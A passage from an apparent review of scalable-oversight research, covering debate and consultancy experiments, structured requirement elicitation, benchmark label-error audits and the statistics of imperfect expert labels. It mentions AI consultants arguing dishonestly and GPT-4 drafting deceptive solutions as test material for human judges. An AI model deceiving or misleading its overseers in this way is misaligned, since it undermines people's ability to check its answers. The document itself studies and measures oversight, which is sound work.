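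A further difficulty is that people often have opinions about law, medicine or technology, and some of those opinions are wrong. Science-fiction stories avoid this problem because nobody has an opinion about a story they have not read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited judges who either accepted or doubted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and asked them to assess factual claims about the disease. Debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy in both groups, but it helped the sceptics less, although they were the people oversight most needed to correct.

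Consultancy scores from different experiments are also hard to compare, because the consultant may be right half the time or most of the time. In the hidden-story studies the consultant was right half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have scored 50%. Judges who scored 74% could therefore often tell honest consultants from dishonest ones. The control group in the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues also scored 74%, but its model was right 75% of the time, so the group showed no such ability. In their 2026 paper, they wrote that they knew of no public test with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten a frontier model that gave its own best answer and argued for it.

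### Missing ability to specify or check a product

Every experiment so far has asked people to choose between answers. Someone who asks a model to build a website has no list of options to choose from, and their request may be incomplete. A professional would know to ask about security, error handling and different kinds of user. A layperson may have preferences about all of these without knowing that these choices need to be made, and may be unable to tell whether the finished code matches those preferences.

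Zhou and colleagues designed a system to help with the first half of this problem. It breaks a short request, such as one for a recipe-sharing site, into a tree of smaller decisions. At each branch, it asks the user to pick or rank options, and the user can also answer that the decision is unimportant or too hard to understand. The system records the user's preferences from each reply, uses them to revise the remaining questions, and finally writes a requirements document for the site.

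Zhou and colleagues took real websites, had language models write a requirements document for each, and treated that document as what the user wanted. They scored each new document by the share of those requirements it satisfied. With GPT-5, the structured questions scored 0.670, compared with 0.503 for ordinary conversation and 0.481 for a coding tool that wrote the document straight from the request. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lead was much smaller, at 0.618 compared with 0.565 and 0.597 respectively.

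The paper's headline improvement of 54% comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro and is relative to ordinary conversation, which scored 0.359. Conversation did worse than having the same model write the document straight from the request, which scored 0.464. The improvement over that higher score was about 19%.

The users and the scorer in these comparisons were language models, with DeepSeek-R1 playing the non-expert in all 37 test cases. The researchers compared DeepSeek-R1's replies with those of human annotators on 272 samples. The model agreed with the humans 67.7% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 72.2% of the time. This suggests that the model chose the option that fitted the target document about as well as a human stand-in would, but it doesn't show that the model had a non-expert's limitations.

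The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 the whole target document and told it to behave like someone who could not have written it. There is some reason to doubt that it did. They chose this model because Claude and GPT-5 did not imitate such a person convincingly and failed to say that they didn't know or didn't care. A real layperson's ignorance doesn't depend on following instructions, and may lead them to choose the wrong option confidently.

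One real non-expert used the system on ten cases, and the documents came closer to the target during the interaction. This person also worked from requirements supplied by the researchers, so they did not have to work out what they wanted. In one case, the goal was a tool to monitor how fast a website loads around the world. The system's questions covered how sensitive the alerts should be, how to define "slow", and which regions to include. The user accepted the system's recommendation on the first two and chose global coverage for the third. The finished document satisfied many of the target's requirements but left out two technical ones, access for other programs and a command-line tool.

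That exchange shows that structured questions let people check whether an option matches something they already want, such as coverage of the whole world. But when people accept a recommendation on a choice they don't understand, they leave the decision to the model they are meant to be supervising. If no question covers a requirement, they have nothing to check. Unlike the judge of a hidden-story debate, the user has no opposing debater with an incentive to point out what is missing.

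This experiment also divides the relevant knowledge between the expert and the non-expert. In the other experiments, the expert could give the correct answer without consulting the non-expert. Here, a professional developer knows how to specify a website, but only the user knows what it is for, so the developer would need to ask questions. The study reports no score for a developer directing the same model on the same user's behalf, so the fraction of the gap closed can't be calculated and compared with those from the debate experiments. A score of 0.670 means that the document met about two-thirds of the listed requirements, and a professional might have met nearly all of them or only slightly more than the user did.

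Whether non-experts can check the finished product remains largely untested. Zhou and colleagues mostly scored requirements documents, because reviewing a full codebase takes considerable expertise. They also had a coding model build websites from some of the documents, and those based on the structured questions matched the target better, scoring 0.656 against 0.338. But a language model made that assessment too, and the non-experts never had to judge for themselves whether the software did what they had asked.

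## Where expert labels come from and how often they are wrong

A participant in a sandwiching experiment scores a point for choosing the gold label, whether or not that label is correct. It usually is, but audits of well-known benchmarks have found faults in anywhere from a few per cent to more than 40% of the questions. The rate depends heavily on how people wrote and checked the answers.

### Four ways to make a gold label

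The cheapest way to get expert labels is to copy a published answer key. For example, students collected MMLU's questions and answers from free sources online. The original key may contain mistakes, and copying can add more. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested language models on statistics exams, checked every multiple-choice question that no more than one model answered correctly. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam and none in two other exams. This method could not find a wrong key that more than one model had also chosen.

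In other benchmarks, a single expert writes both the question and the answer. Experts know what they meant, so they can easily miss another way to read the question. A mistake in their reasoning will also end up in the answer key unless someone else works through the problem.

Validators are experts who check the answer key by answering the question without seeing the key. If a validator's answer differs from the key, either one may be wrong, or the question may be flawed. If they match, the key is probably right, unless the question's author and the validator made the same mistake.

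Researchers can also have several experts judge each item independently and keep the label that most or all of them give. This can correct one expert's slip, but not a false belief that most of them share. Researchers often drop the items on which the experts disagree, so experts agree more on the remaining questions than they do on the subject in general.

### GPQA

Rein and colleagues published GPQA in 2023, partly for use in oversight experiments. They wanted questions that experts could answer but capable people outside the field could not, even with plenty of time and a search engine. The benchmark has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each.

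An expert wrote each question and explained the answer. A second expert in the same field tried to answer it and gave feedback, and the first could then revise the question once. A third expert answered the revised version. Three skilled people from outside the field also tried to answer it, with unrestricted web access.

Experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. Non-experts could earn large bonuses for correct answers, and they spent more than 35 minutes on the average question. Their effort matters because a low score from people who gave up early would not show that the questions required expertise. The whole process took roughly two hours of work per question and cost about $120,000.

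*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the non-experts were right 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The expert validators chose the keyed answer 65% of the time across all the questions the researchers had collected, before any filtering. The researchers then read the validators' comments and found that in a quarter of the cases where a validator had disagreed with the key, the validator had explained their own mistake. Counting these cases as agreements gives 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35, or about 74%.

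The other 26% includes wrong keys and questions with no single right answer, but also validators' own mistakes that they never noticed, so it is not a label error rate. Validators' mistakes probably account for a good share of the disagreements, because the questions were very hard and two specialists in the same part of a field may know different things. The true label error rate before filtering could exceed 26% only if validators had often agreed with wrong keys.

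Most researchers use a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. A question qualified only if both validators chose the keyed answer, or if one chose it and the other made a demonstrable mistake. Most of the non-experts also had to get it wrong. The agreement rule removes many wrong keys, but it keeps any that the validators endorsed by mistake. The rule about non-experts guarantees a wide gap between the groups, but part of that gap is luck. A new group of non-experts would probably do somewhat better than the group used to select the questions.

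One physics question in GPQA still contained errors after validation. It attributed certain mathematical operators to a quantum state, although only a process acting on states can have them, and it gave a wrong coefficient. The first validator liked the question. The second pointed out the faulty wording, but only after the author's single round of revision. A physicist who read the question later said that the keyed option could still be identified as the right one, so a question with mistakes can still have a usable gold label.

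### What the audits found

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, looking up the original source where they could find it. More than 9% of the sampled questions were faulty, and the researchers estimated a rate of 6.49% for the whole benchmark, in which the subjects differ in size. They counted a question as faulty if the wording or options were unclear, if it had no correct option or several, or if the key was wrong. The share of gold labels that are wrong is therefore below 6.49%.

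In virology, 57% of the questions were faulty, and about a third had the wrong answer marked as correct. Many of the mismarked questions were easy, such as one about the description of a pandemic, so the mistakes probably arose when someone extracted the questions from a textbook.

The audit's own judgements were also uncertain. Gema and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how well three annotators agreed on whether questions were faulty. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 1 in formal logic but only 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality.

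In professional law and formal logic, language models scored at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised the published answer keys, because models that worked out the true answers should have scored worse on the faulty questions.

Memorisation also makes it harder to estimate GPQA Diamond's error rate from models' scores. Rein, GPQA's lead author, has estimated that between 74% and 100% of the keys are correct. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, suspect that the lower figure is too cautious, because OpenAI's o3 model reportedly scored 87.7%. By September 2026, the best score listed in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* was 95.45%. This would mean that fewer than 5% of the keys were wrong if models never matched a wrong key, but they can do so by memorising it or by making the same mistake as the question's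 author.

Recchia and colleagues also had 20 experts, 17 of them with a PhD in a relevant field, examine the questions directly. The researchers marked 7 of the 198 questions (3.5%) as unreliable because these experts disagreed with the question writers. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's original validators had also expressed doubt. The experts reviewed worked solutions that argued for the keyed answer, which may have made them less likely to dispute it than if they had solved the problem from scratch.

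Statistics can suggest which answer keys to check. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the pattern of many models' answers to rank questions by how suspicious their keys looked, and six of 165 GPQA Diamond questions stood out. On these six, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones converged on the same option, which the key marked wrong. A wrong key would produce this pattern, but so would an option designed to mislead non-experts. The researchers treated all the GPQA keys as correct because non-experts could not reliably judge them, so the six are not confirmed errors.

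Audits of Humanity's Last Exam have found much higher error rates. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gathered 2,500 questions from experts in dozens of subjects, rejecting any that leading models could already answer. Reviewers then assessed the remaining questions, but in the first round they did not have to fully verify a question writer's reasoning if this would take more than five minutes.

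Rejecting the questions that models get right makes wrong keys more common, because a model that gives the true answer to a wrongly keyed question is marked as having failed. Suppose that 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong key and that models never give the keyed answer to these. If models answer half of the sound questions correctly, the filter removes that half but keeps every wrongly keyed question, so the share of wrong keys rises to about 10%. If they answer 90% correctly, the share rises to about 34%.

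FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to audit the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted around 30% of the answers and supported around 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have only ever made five atoms of it, and theory predicts that it is a solid.

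The exam's organisers then reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. If a single dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the figure would have been 25%. Part of the difference between the two audits may therefore come from how they combined the experts' opinions.

An audit of the physics questions found even more errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each of 202 text-only questions, and experts reviewed the questions on which every attempt was marked wrong. The audit classed 86 of the 202 questions (43%) as benchmark errors. It also found 13, 26 and 18 errors in sets of 100 questions from three other physics benchmarks. Across all four benchmarks, it reviewed 250 questions on which the model's answer had been marked wrong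 and found the benchmark at fault in 143 (57%). Nobody reviewed the answers marked correct, so the count leaves out any wrong answer key that the model matched.

An earlier audit of the same exam, *HLE-Verified* (2026), had recorded relatively few defects in physics. A strong model's repeated failures may have led the later reviewers to errors that others had missed. They may also have been too ready to believe the model, whose answer they were regrading.

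Expert work can contain errors even in mathematics, where a proof can settle who is right. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged "fatal errors" in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid.

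The corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. These totals do not separate wrong answers from unclear wording or other faults, so the label error rate may have been lower than 42%. Even so, expert vetting had missed a great many errors. A reviewer who does not spend hours solving such a problem can judge whether it looks sound, but not whether the answer is right.

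### How far experts agree on where an error lies

Overseers often need to find the faulty step in a long argument, but someone can reject a bad argument for the wrong reason. To test whether an oversight method helps people find the real fault, researchers need gold labels for the errors themselves. Recchia and colleagues created FindTheFlaws for this purpose, a set of five datasets of long solutions, some correct and some flawed.

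One dataset covers law, surgery and Lojban. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 452 arguments, supporting both answers to each of 113 questions. Two experts read every sentence in the surgery and Lojban arguments, and three lawyers did the same for the legal ones. They marked anything that seemed untrue, illogical or misleading and explained why. The researchers labelled a sentence flawed if at least two experts objected to it and correct if none did. They set aside sentences with a single objection as ambiguous.

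For a medical dataset, two clinicians answered each exam question and criticised GPT-4's answer without seeing the answer key. For the GPQA Diamond dataset, GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts made the errors subtler and recorded the first wrong step. The researchers also had GPT-4 insert errors into solutions to mathematics and science problems, and checked the results themselves. For the last dataset, two programmers judged whether each program solved its problem and supplied test cases to support their verdict.

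Agreement varied widely by subject:

| Material | Original experts agree on the verdict | Further experts identify the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programs | 96.6% | not tested |
| Sentences about Lojban | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Sentences about law | 80.3% | 58.7% |
| Sentences about surgery | 79.9% | 84.6% |
| Hard medical exam questions | 60.8% | 34.4% |

For the medical exam questions, the verdict is which of five answers is right. The right-hand column covers only material that the researchers had labelled flawed. A Claude model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error.

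Agreement was highest for computer programs, where people can settle a dispute by running the code. In law, the additional expert objected to about 82% of the flawed sentences but identified the same error in only 59%, so the experts often agreed that a sentence was wrong but disagreed about why. In Lojban, the additional expert missed about 13% of the flawed sentences but gave a matching explanation for all the others.

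No second expert looked for the first wrong step in the GPQA Diamond or mathematics and science solutions. The agreement figures for these datasets, 73.8% and 92.6%, measure how often the recorded location of that step matched the judgement of a language model that was shown both the correct and the flawed solution.

Setting aside the ambiguous sentences made the labels more reliable but did not remove all disagreement. In a sample of 204 sentences about surgery, the two original experts agreed on 82%. Three other clinicians then judged the sentences the two had agreed on, and their majority verdict matched 91% of the labels.

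Agreement on the medical exam questions was low partly because of how the researchers chose them. They wanted questions that were hard for GPT-4, so they selected a set in which it had got 80% wrong according to the published key. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this would favour questions with wrong keys. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician chose the keyed answer. Either the key or both clinicians may have been wrong. Many of the clinicians had trained in the United Kingdom, while the exam is based on American practice. The researchers labelled these 97 questions unreliable and left them out of their main results.

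The clinicians' judgements may also have depended on what they knew about the model. For the last 170 questions, the researchers told them that GPT-4 had got only 20% of the set right according to the key. The one clinician who answered every question then agreed with GPT-4 58% of the time, down from 69%, and with the key 58% of the time, up from 46%. The other clinicians showed no significant change. This is a reason to have experts choose their own answer before seeing the model's.

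### Which errors a second expert would catch

Clerical errors are the easiest to catch. Some of MMLU's chemistry questions ran over several lines in the original source, and faulty extraction turned part of the question into the first answer option and dropped the last option. Any expert who tried to answer such a question would notice. A second expert should also catch most factual slips by a single author. *HLE-Verified* gives the example of a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the eye's movements. The answer key located the damage in the wrong part of the brainstem, and another neurologist would probably have given the right location, the midbrain. But validators catch these errors only if they work out the answer themselves, which could take days for a FrontierMath problem.

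Ambiguous questions are harder to catch because a second expert may make the same unstated assumption as the author. For example, MMLU's professional law questions assume American law without specifying it. An American lawyer could agree with every answer in the key and never notice the omission. A validator with a different background from the author, such as a British lawyer, is more likely to notice it.

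On some questions, experts disagree because their field has not settled the matter. One of the Lojban experts objected to 18 of the 48 questions, saying that both of the sentences offered as answers broke a grammar rule. The other replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking that kind of rule makes a sentence ungrammatical, and that the official answers were still clearly better. Adding a second expert can reveal such a dispute but not resolve it, and if a third expert created a majority, the majority could still be wrong. Recchia and colleagues kept the 18 questions but marked them so that other researchers could leave them out.

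A second expert is least likely to catch a mistake that is common throughout the profession, because they will probably make it too. In a mild example from school mathematics, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes many answer keys based on the same misreading of "constant rate". They calculate depreciation or percentage growth by subtracting or adding the same amount each time, instead of the same percentage. The researchers used statistics on models' answers to select fifty suspicious questions, and an expert who reviewed them found 16 invalid ones that an earlier revision had missed.

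That expert could recognise the mistakes because the correct mathematics is well known. If a whole field is mistaken, expert review and literature searches will not reveal the wrong key. The audits of GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and the physics benchmarks relied on experts or published research to decide which keys were wrong, so their error rates leave out mistakes that experts in general still make.

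## How wrong expert labels change the measured gap

When a gold label is wrong, a correct answer scores zero and an answer that matches the label scores a point. How much this distorts a sandwiching result depends on how many labels are wrong and who makes the same mistakes. The calculations below use only elementary probability and are original except where a source is named.

### When errors are independent

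Let a be a person's true accuracy, e the label error rate and k the number of options per question. Suppose that the person is as accurate on mislabelled questions as on the rest and spreads their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. They can then earn a point in two ways. They can be right where the label is also right, which happens on a share a(1 − e) of the questions. Or they can be wrong where the label is wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option, which has a chance of 1 in k − 1. Together these give

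measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e/(k − 1)

Wrong labels therefore multiply every difference between two scores by

1 − ek/(k − 1)

For MMLU, the audit by Gema and colleagues puts e, the share of wrong labels, at 6.5% or less. With e at 6.5% and four options, the measured gain is 0.913 times the true gain, so a true gain of 20 points shows up as 18.3. An experiment would need about a fifth more questions to detect it than if every label were correct.

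With two options, the factor is 1 − 2e. If half of the labels are wrong, it is zero, and experts score no better than people who guess. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, make a similar argument about questions on which experts disagree. They used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, took the majority view as the gold label, and scored three other radiologists and several AI models against it. One task was to spot support devices, such as pacemakers. Where the five had agreed unanimously, the other radiologists were right 98% of the time and Google's Gemini 3 was right 72% of the time. Where the five had split three to two, the scores were 67% and 62%, and Gemini 3 scored slightly higher than the radiologists on F1, a measure that combines missed findings and false alarms. Only 50 X-rays had split the radiologists, though.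 Those images were also probably harder to read, so part of the narrowing may be real.

The fraction of the gap closed does not change if researchers score the experts on the same labels, because the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor. The fraction comes out too low if researchers instead assume that experts would score 100%. Suppose an oversight method raises people's true accuracy from 60% to 100%. With e = 0.065 and four options, their measured accuracy rises from 57.0% to 93.5%. Assuming a 100% expert score then gives a fraction of 36.5/43.0, or about 85%, although the method has closed the whole gap.

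The 2022 experiment may have a milder version of this problem. Bowman and colleagues used 90% as the expert accuracy on MMLU, which was an estimate for a hypothetical committee rather than a score on MMLU's labels. If the committee's true accuracy were 90%, it would score about 84.4% on those labels, and the assisted vote would have closed 65% of the gap instead of 50%.

Many tasks have no fixed options, and an expert simply accepts or rejects each answer. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the corresponding formula. If checkers accept a share s of the right answers and a share α of the wrong ones, then

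measured accuracy = sa + α(1 − a)

and the factor is s − α. Checkers who accept 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would shrink every difference by 15%.

### When the label and the answer share an error

If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, someone who answers every question correctly scores 1 − e, and anyone who scores higher must have matched some wrong labels. *TamilEOT* (2026), which introduces a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, applies this reasoning to its own labels. It estimates that 97.1% of them are correct and states that a score much above this "would mean agreeing with labeller error".

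Such agreement is likely when the person being scored learned from the same textbooks as the person who wrote the label. To allow for it, drop the assumption of independence and divide the questions into two groups. On correctly labelled questions, measured and true accuracy are identical. On mislabelled questions, let c be the rate at which the person is right and r the rate at which they repeat the wrong label. Then

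measured accuracy − true accuracy = e(r − c)

A single score can be wrong by up to e in either direction, so a gain, which is the difference between two scores, can be wrong by up to 2e. For MMLU, 2e is 13 points, slightly more than the 12-point gap between the assisted vote (78%) and the expert estimate (90%). But 2e overstates the possible error in that gap, because the expert estimate was not a score on MMLU's labels. If 90% is the committee's true accuracy, wrong labels affect only the vote's score, and the vote's true accuracy is between 71.5% and 84.5%.

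For the error to reach 2e, people would also have to answer every mislabelled question correctly without the model's help and match the wrong label on every one with it. In a more plausible case, unassisted people might be right on 50% of the mislabelled questions and match the wrong label on 20%. With the model's help, they might be right on 30% and match the wrong label on 50%. The measured gain would then be about 3 points too large.

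The shift could happen because the model has memorised the answer key, as Gema and colleagues suspected of models on some MMLU subjects. A participant who accepts the model's answer then repeats the key's mistakes, while an unassisted participant does not. Medical statisticians have studied the same situation when comparing two diagnostic tests against an imperfect reference test. In the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the difference in accuracy between two tests was strongly biased only when the errors of just one test correlated strongly with the reference's.

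The measured gain can also be too small. If a participant's first answer matches a wrong label and the model's help leads them to the right answer, their score falls. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels in several existing datasets and concluded that language models may perform up to 15% better than their scores indicate. Without checking the labels, researchers can't tell whether errors have inflated or reduced the measured gain.

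*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 71 models made the same mistakes on about 14,000 MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one-third expected if they picked wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies. Wrong labels may explain some of this agreement. If two models both give the true answer to a mislabelled question, they are counted as sharing a mistake. Such cases make up a larger share of accurate models' apparent mistakes because those models make fewer real ones.

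### Why a better system can score lower than an expert

Errors shared with the labels can reverse the order of two scores. For example, a test might have 10,000 four-option questions, 6% of them mislabelled. An AI system has a true accuracy of 97%, and its errors are independent of the labels. An expert has a true accuracy of 94%, but learned the subject from the same sources as the people who wrote the labels. On the mislabelled questions, the expert repeats the wrong label half the time and gives the right answer 40% of the time.

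| Out of 10,000 questions | Expert | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Right, on the 9,400 with correct labels | 9,160 | 9,118 |
| Right, on the 600 with wrong labels | 240 | 582 |
| Repeats the wrong label, on the same 600 | 300 | 6 |
| Truly right | 9,400 (94.0%) | 9,700 (97.0%) |
| Earns a point | 9,460 (94.6%) | 9,124 (91.2%) |

The system is 3 points more accurate than the expert but scores more than 3 points lower against these labels. If researchers deleted the mislabelled questions, the expert would still lead by 97.4% to 97.0%, because the expert does slightly better on the correctly labelled ones. The system does better only on the mislabelled questions, so researchers would see its advantage only if they corrected those labels.

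The example assumes that the system does not share the profession's mistakes. A system trained on human writing probably shares many of them, so its score would fall less. It would still lose points for each mistake it corrected.

This problem is worst near and above expert level. Label errors cannot reverse a true difference of more than 2e, which is 12 points when e = 0.06. The gap between a layperson at 60% and an expert at 94% is 34 points, well above that limit. But a system can beat an expert who is right 94% of the time by at most 6 points, so label errors could hide or reverse any lead it might have.

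Some right answers are marked wrong because the expert labels are wrong, and these make up a larger share of apparent mistakes when the answerer is more accurate. Assuming the answerer's errors are independent of the label errors, about 8% of the answers marked wrong are in fact right for someone who is truly right 60% of the time. For the system that is truly right 97% of the time, the share is about 66%.

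Kim and colleagues observed this pattern when they used one model's answers as the key for scoring other models. Models less accurate than that one scored too high because they shared some of the key's errors, while more accurate models scored too low because they got no credit for correct answers where the key was wrong.

Errors in human labels have narrowly reversed the ranking of two models at least once. On all of MMLU's virology questions, an early version of GPT-4 scored 60% and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model scored 57%. When Gema and colleagues kept only the sound questions from their sample, GPT-4 scored 86% and Llama scored 93%. The sample had only about 43 sound questions, so Llama's lead amounts to three questions.

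### Checking the labels again

A blind re-check by a second expert can remove slips, but not the mistakes that both experts make. If the second expert repeats half of the wrong labels, at least half remain. A third expert, or a model trained on the same literature, is most likely to repeat these remaining errors. The re-check therefore lowers the label error rate e, but r is probably higher on the wrong labels that remain.

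*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how much a second reading can miss. The study, done at OpenAI, used answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated flawless. When other contractors rated such answers without help, they gave only 6% a substantially lower rating. When an AI critic had reported a problem and contractors could read its critique, they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second group included only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. The critic also sometimes invented problems, and contractors may have accepted some of them as real after reading its critiques.

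A second expert who hasn't seen the answer key gives an answer that is independent of it, but not necessarily accurate. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* draws this distinction for a dental disease. A specialist who reads a three-dimensional scan without seeing the ordinary X-ray gives an independent diagnosis, but such scans detect only about 90% of the disease that tissue samples confirm.

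When two experts disagree on a label, researchers often ask a third to decide. Elangovan and colleagues argue that the third expert's answer is only one more opinion, since a different expert might have chosen the other label.

It takes less work to review only the questions on which the person or model being scored disagrees with the key. Medical researchers call this discrepancy analysis. According to *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, they typically advise against it because it gives biased estimates. The bias tends to make the test look more accurate than it is. *Commercial Nucleic-Acid Amplification Tests for Diagnosis of Pulmonary Tuberculosis in Respiratory Specimens* uses results from before disagreements were resolved, when available, because resolving them raises the estimates of accuracy.

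For example, suppose flawless adjudicators review every question on which the expert in the table lost a point. They restore the 240 points the expert deserved but never check the 300 the expert gained by matching wrong labels. The expert's score rises from 94.6% to 97.0%, further from the true 94%. The same procedure brings the system's score to 97.1%, so the two appear almost equal.

The remedy works much better if researchers apply every correction to both scores. The system disagrees with 594 of the 600 wrong labels, so nearly all of them are reviewed, and both scores end up within 0.1 points of the truth. Confident disagreement from a model is a useful reason to review a label. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, more than two-thirds of the labels that a model rejected with over 95% confidence were human errors. But real adjudicators make mistakes too, and if they share the expert's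 false beliefs, they will uphold the wrong labels that matter most.

### Estimating the errors of several raters

Researchers can also leave the labels alone and correct the score. The formula for checkers who accept or reject answers can be solved for true accuracy:

a = (measured accuracy − α)/(s − α)

This correction requires knowing s and α from another source. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* explains that similar corrections in medicine also assume that the test and the reference err independently. They therefore do not solve the problem of shared errors.

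With several raters, researchers can estimate the error rates without gold labels. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to infer patients' true responses from recorded answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes their method as a workhorse for combining labels. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the rater is to give each label for each possible true answer. The algorithm starts with a guess at the true answers, uses it to estimate the matrices, uses the matrices to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates settle.

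The method assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, one rater's mistake makes another's no more likely. In a simplified case, three experts answer questions with two options, and each is right 90% of the time, whichever option is correct. If their errors are independent, any two experts agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the questions. A researcher can then work backwards from the 82% agreement to the 90% accuracy.

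Now suppose half of each expert's mistakes come from a belief the whole profession holds, so all three are wrong together on 5% of the questions. Each is still right 90% of the time, but any two now agree on about 90.5% of the questions. The same calculation then gives each expert an accuracy of 95%, because it counts the shared mistakes as correct answers. A majority vote of the three is wrong on 5.8% of the questions, compared with 2.8% if their errors were independent, and adding more experts with the same belief cannot bring the error rate below 5%.

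*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) relaxes the assumption slightly by allowing raters to share causes of error, as long as the researchers have recorded those causes and included them in the analysis. A researcher could, for example, record where each expert trained. But if the entire profession makes the same error, no recorded difference between experts can account for it.

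AI models used as extra raters can also agree on wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always match it.

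### Planted errors and checks that don't rely on opinion

Researchers can avoid some uncertainty by creating the errors themselves. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers then knew of at least one real bug in each program and could count how often reviewers found it. Both ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code, caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each program.

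The planted bugs were more severe and harder to spot than the natural bugs in the study, all of which a person had already caught. A program with a planted bug may also have other faults, so a reviewer who reports one may be right. People can plant only errors that they recognise as errors, which excludes the false beliefs they share with their profession.

The same technique could measure how well experts re-check an answer key. Suppose researchers deliberately change some labels, and the re-checkers catch 80% of the changes and find errors in 4% of the other labels. The original label error rate would be about 5% (4% / 0.8). This estimate is too low if natural errors are harder to catch than planted ones, which is likely for errors that have already survived one review.

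A proof or an experiment can settle some questions without expert opinion. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program against tests, and mistakes in a medical textbook don't change what is in a tissue sample. These checks are the best protection against shared errors, but they can also be wrong. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that pathologists can miss a disease because the sample came from the wrong place. A formal proof may establish a slightly different statement from the one in the question, and a program can pass its tests and still contain a bug. Fuzzy tasks, such as giving advice, have no such check.

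### Partial labels from narrow specialists

Some questions span so many fields that no single expert can answer them. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose asking specialists only which answers they can rule out. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure it isn't heart disease.

In their protocol, each of the k options belongs to one specialist. For each question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's option is correct. A yes gives an ordinary label, and a no rules out one option. The researchers then count how often the AI system's answers avoid the options that specialists ruled out. A wrong answer lands on the ruled-out option only once in k − 1 times, so if q is the share of answers that avoid it,

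estimated accuracy = (k − 1)q − (k − 2)

With four options and q = 0.9, the estimated accuracy is 70%. Each partial label carries less information than an ordinary one, so at a true accuracy of 80%, the method needs 3.5 times as many labels to reach the same precision. This multiple grows with the number of options. In a small test of sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, the estimate from partial labels was more than twice as uncertain as the one from ordinary labels, even with 15 times as many labels.

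The formula also magnifies specialists' mistakes. Let f be the share of partial labels that rule out the correct answer. Following the same steps as for ordinary labels, the estimate becomes

a(1 − (k − 1)f) + (1 − a)f

This has the same effect as ordinary labels with an error rate of (k − 1)f. With four options, specialists who wrongly rule out the correct answer 2% of the time distort the score as much as ordinary labels that are wrong 6% of the time. An AI system that is truly right 97% of the time would again score about 91.2%.

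Partial labels therefore help only if specialists are much more reliable at ruling out an option than at choosing the right one. Yin and colleagues did not test this. They generated the partial labels from known answers, so their simulated specialists never made a mistake. They acknowledge that real specialists may be biased or unsure and that their fields may overlap, and point to existing methods for handling such noisy labels.

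## How large the gap is, and what happens when it widens

Accurate labels would give a better measurement of the gap between non-experts and experts. But the argument for sandwiching also depends on this gap being similar to the one between humans and a superhuman system, in the ways that affect whether an oversight method works. Size is one of them, because a method that works when the difference in ability is small may fail when it is large.

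### Two gaps without a common scale

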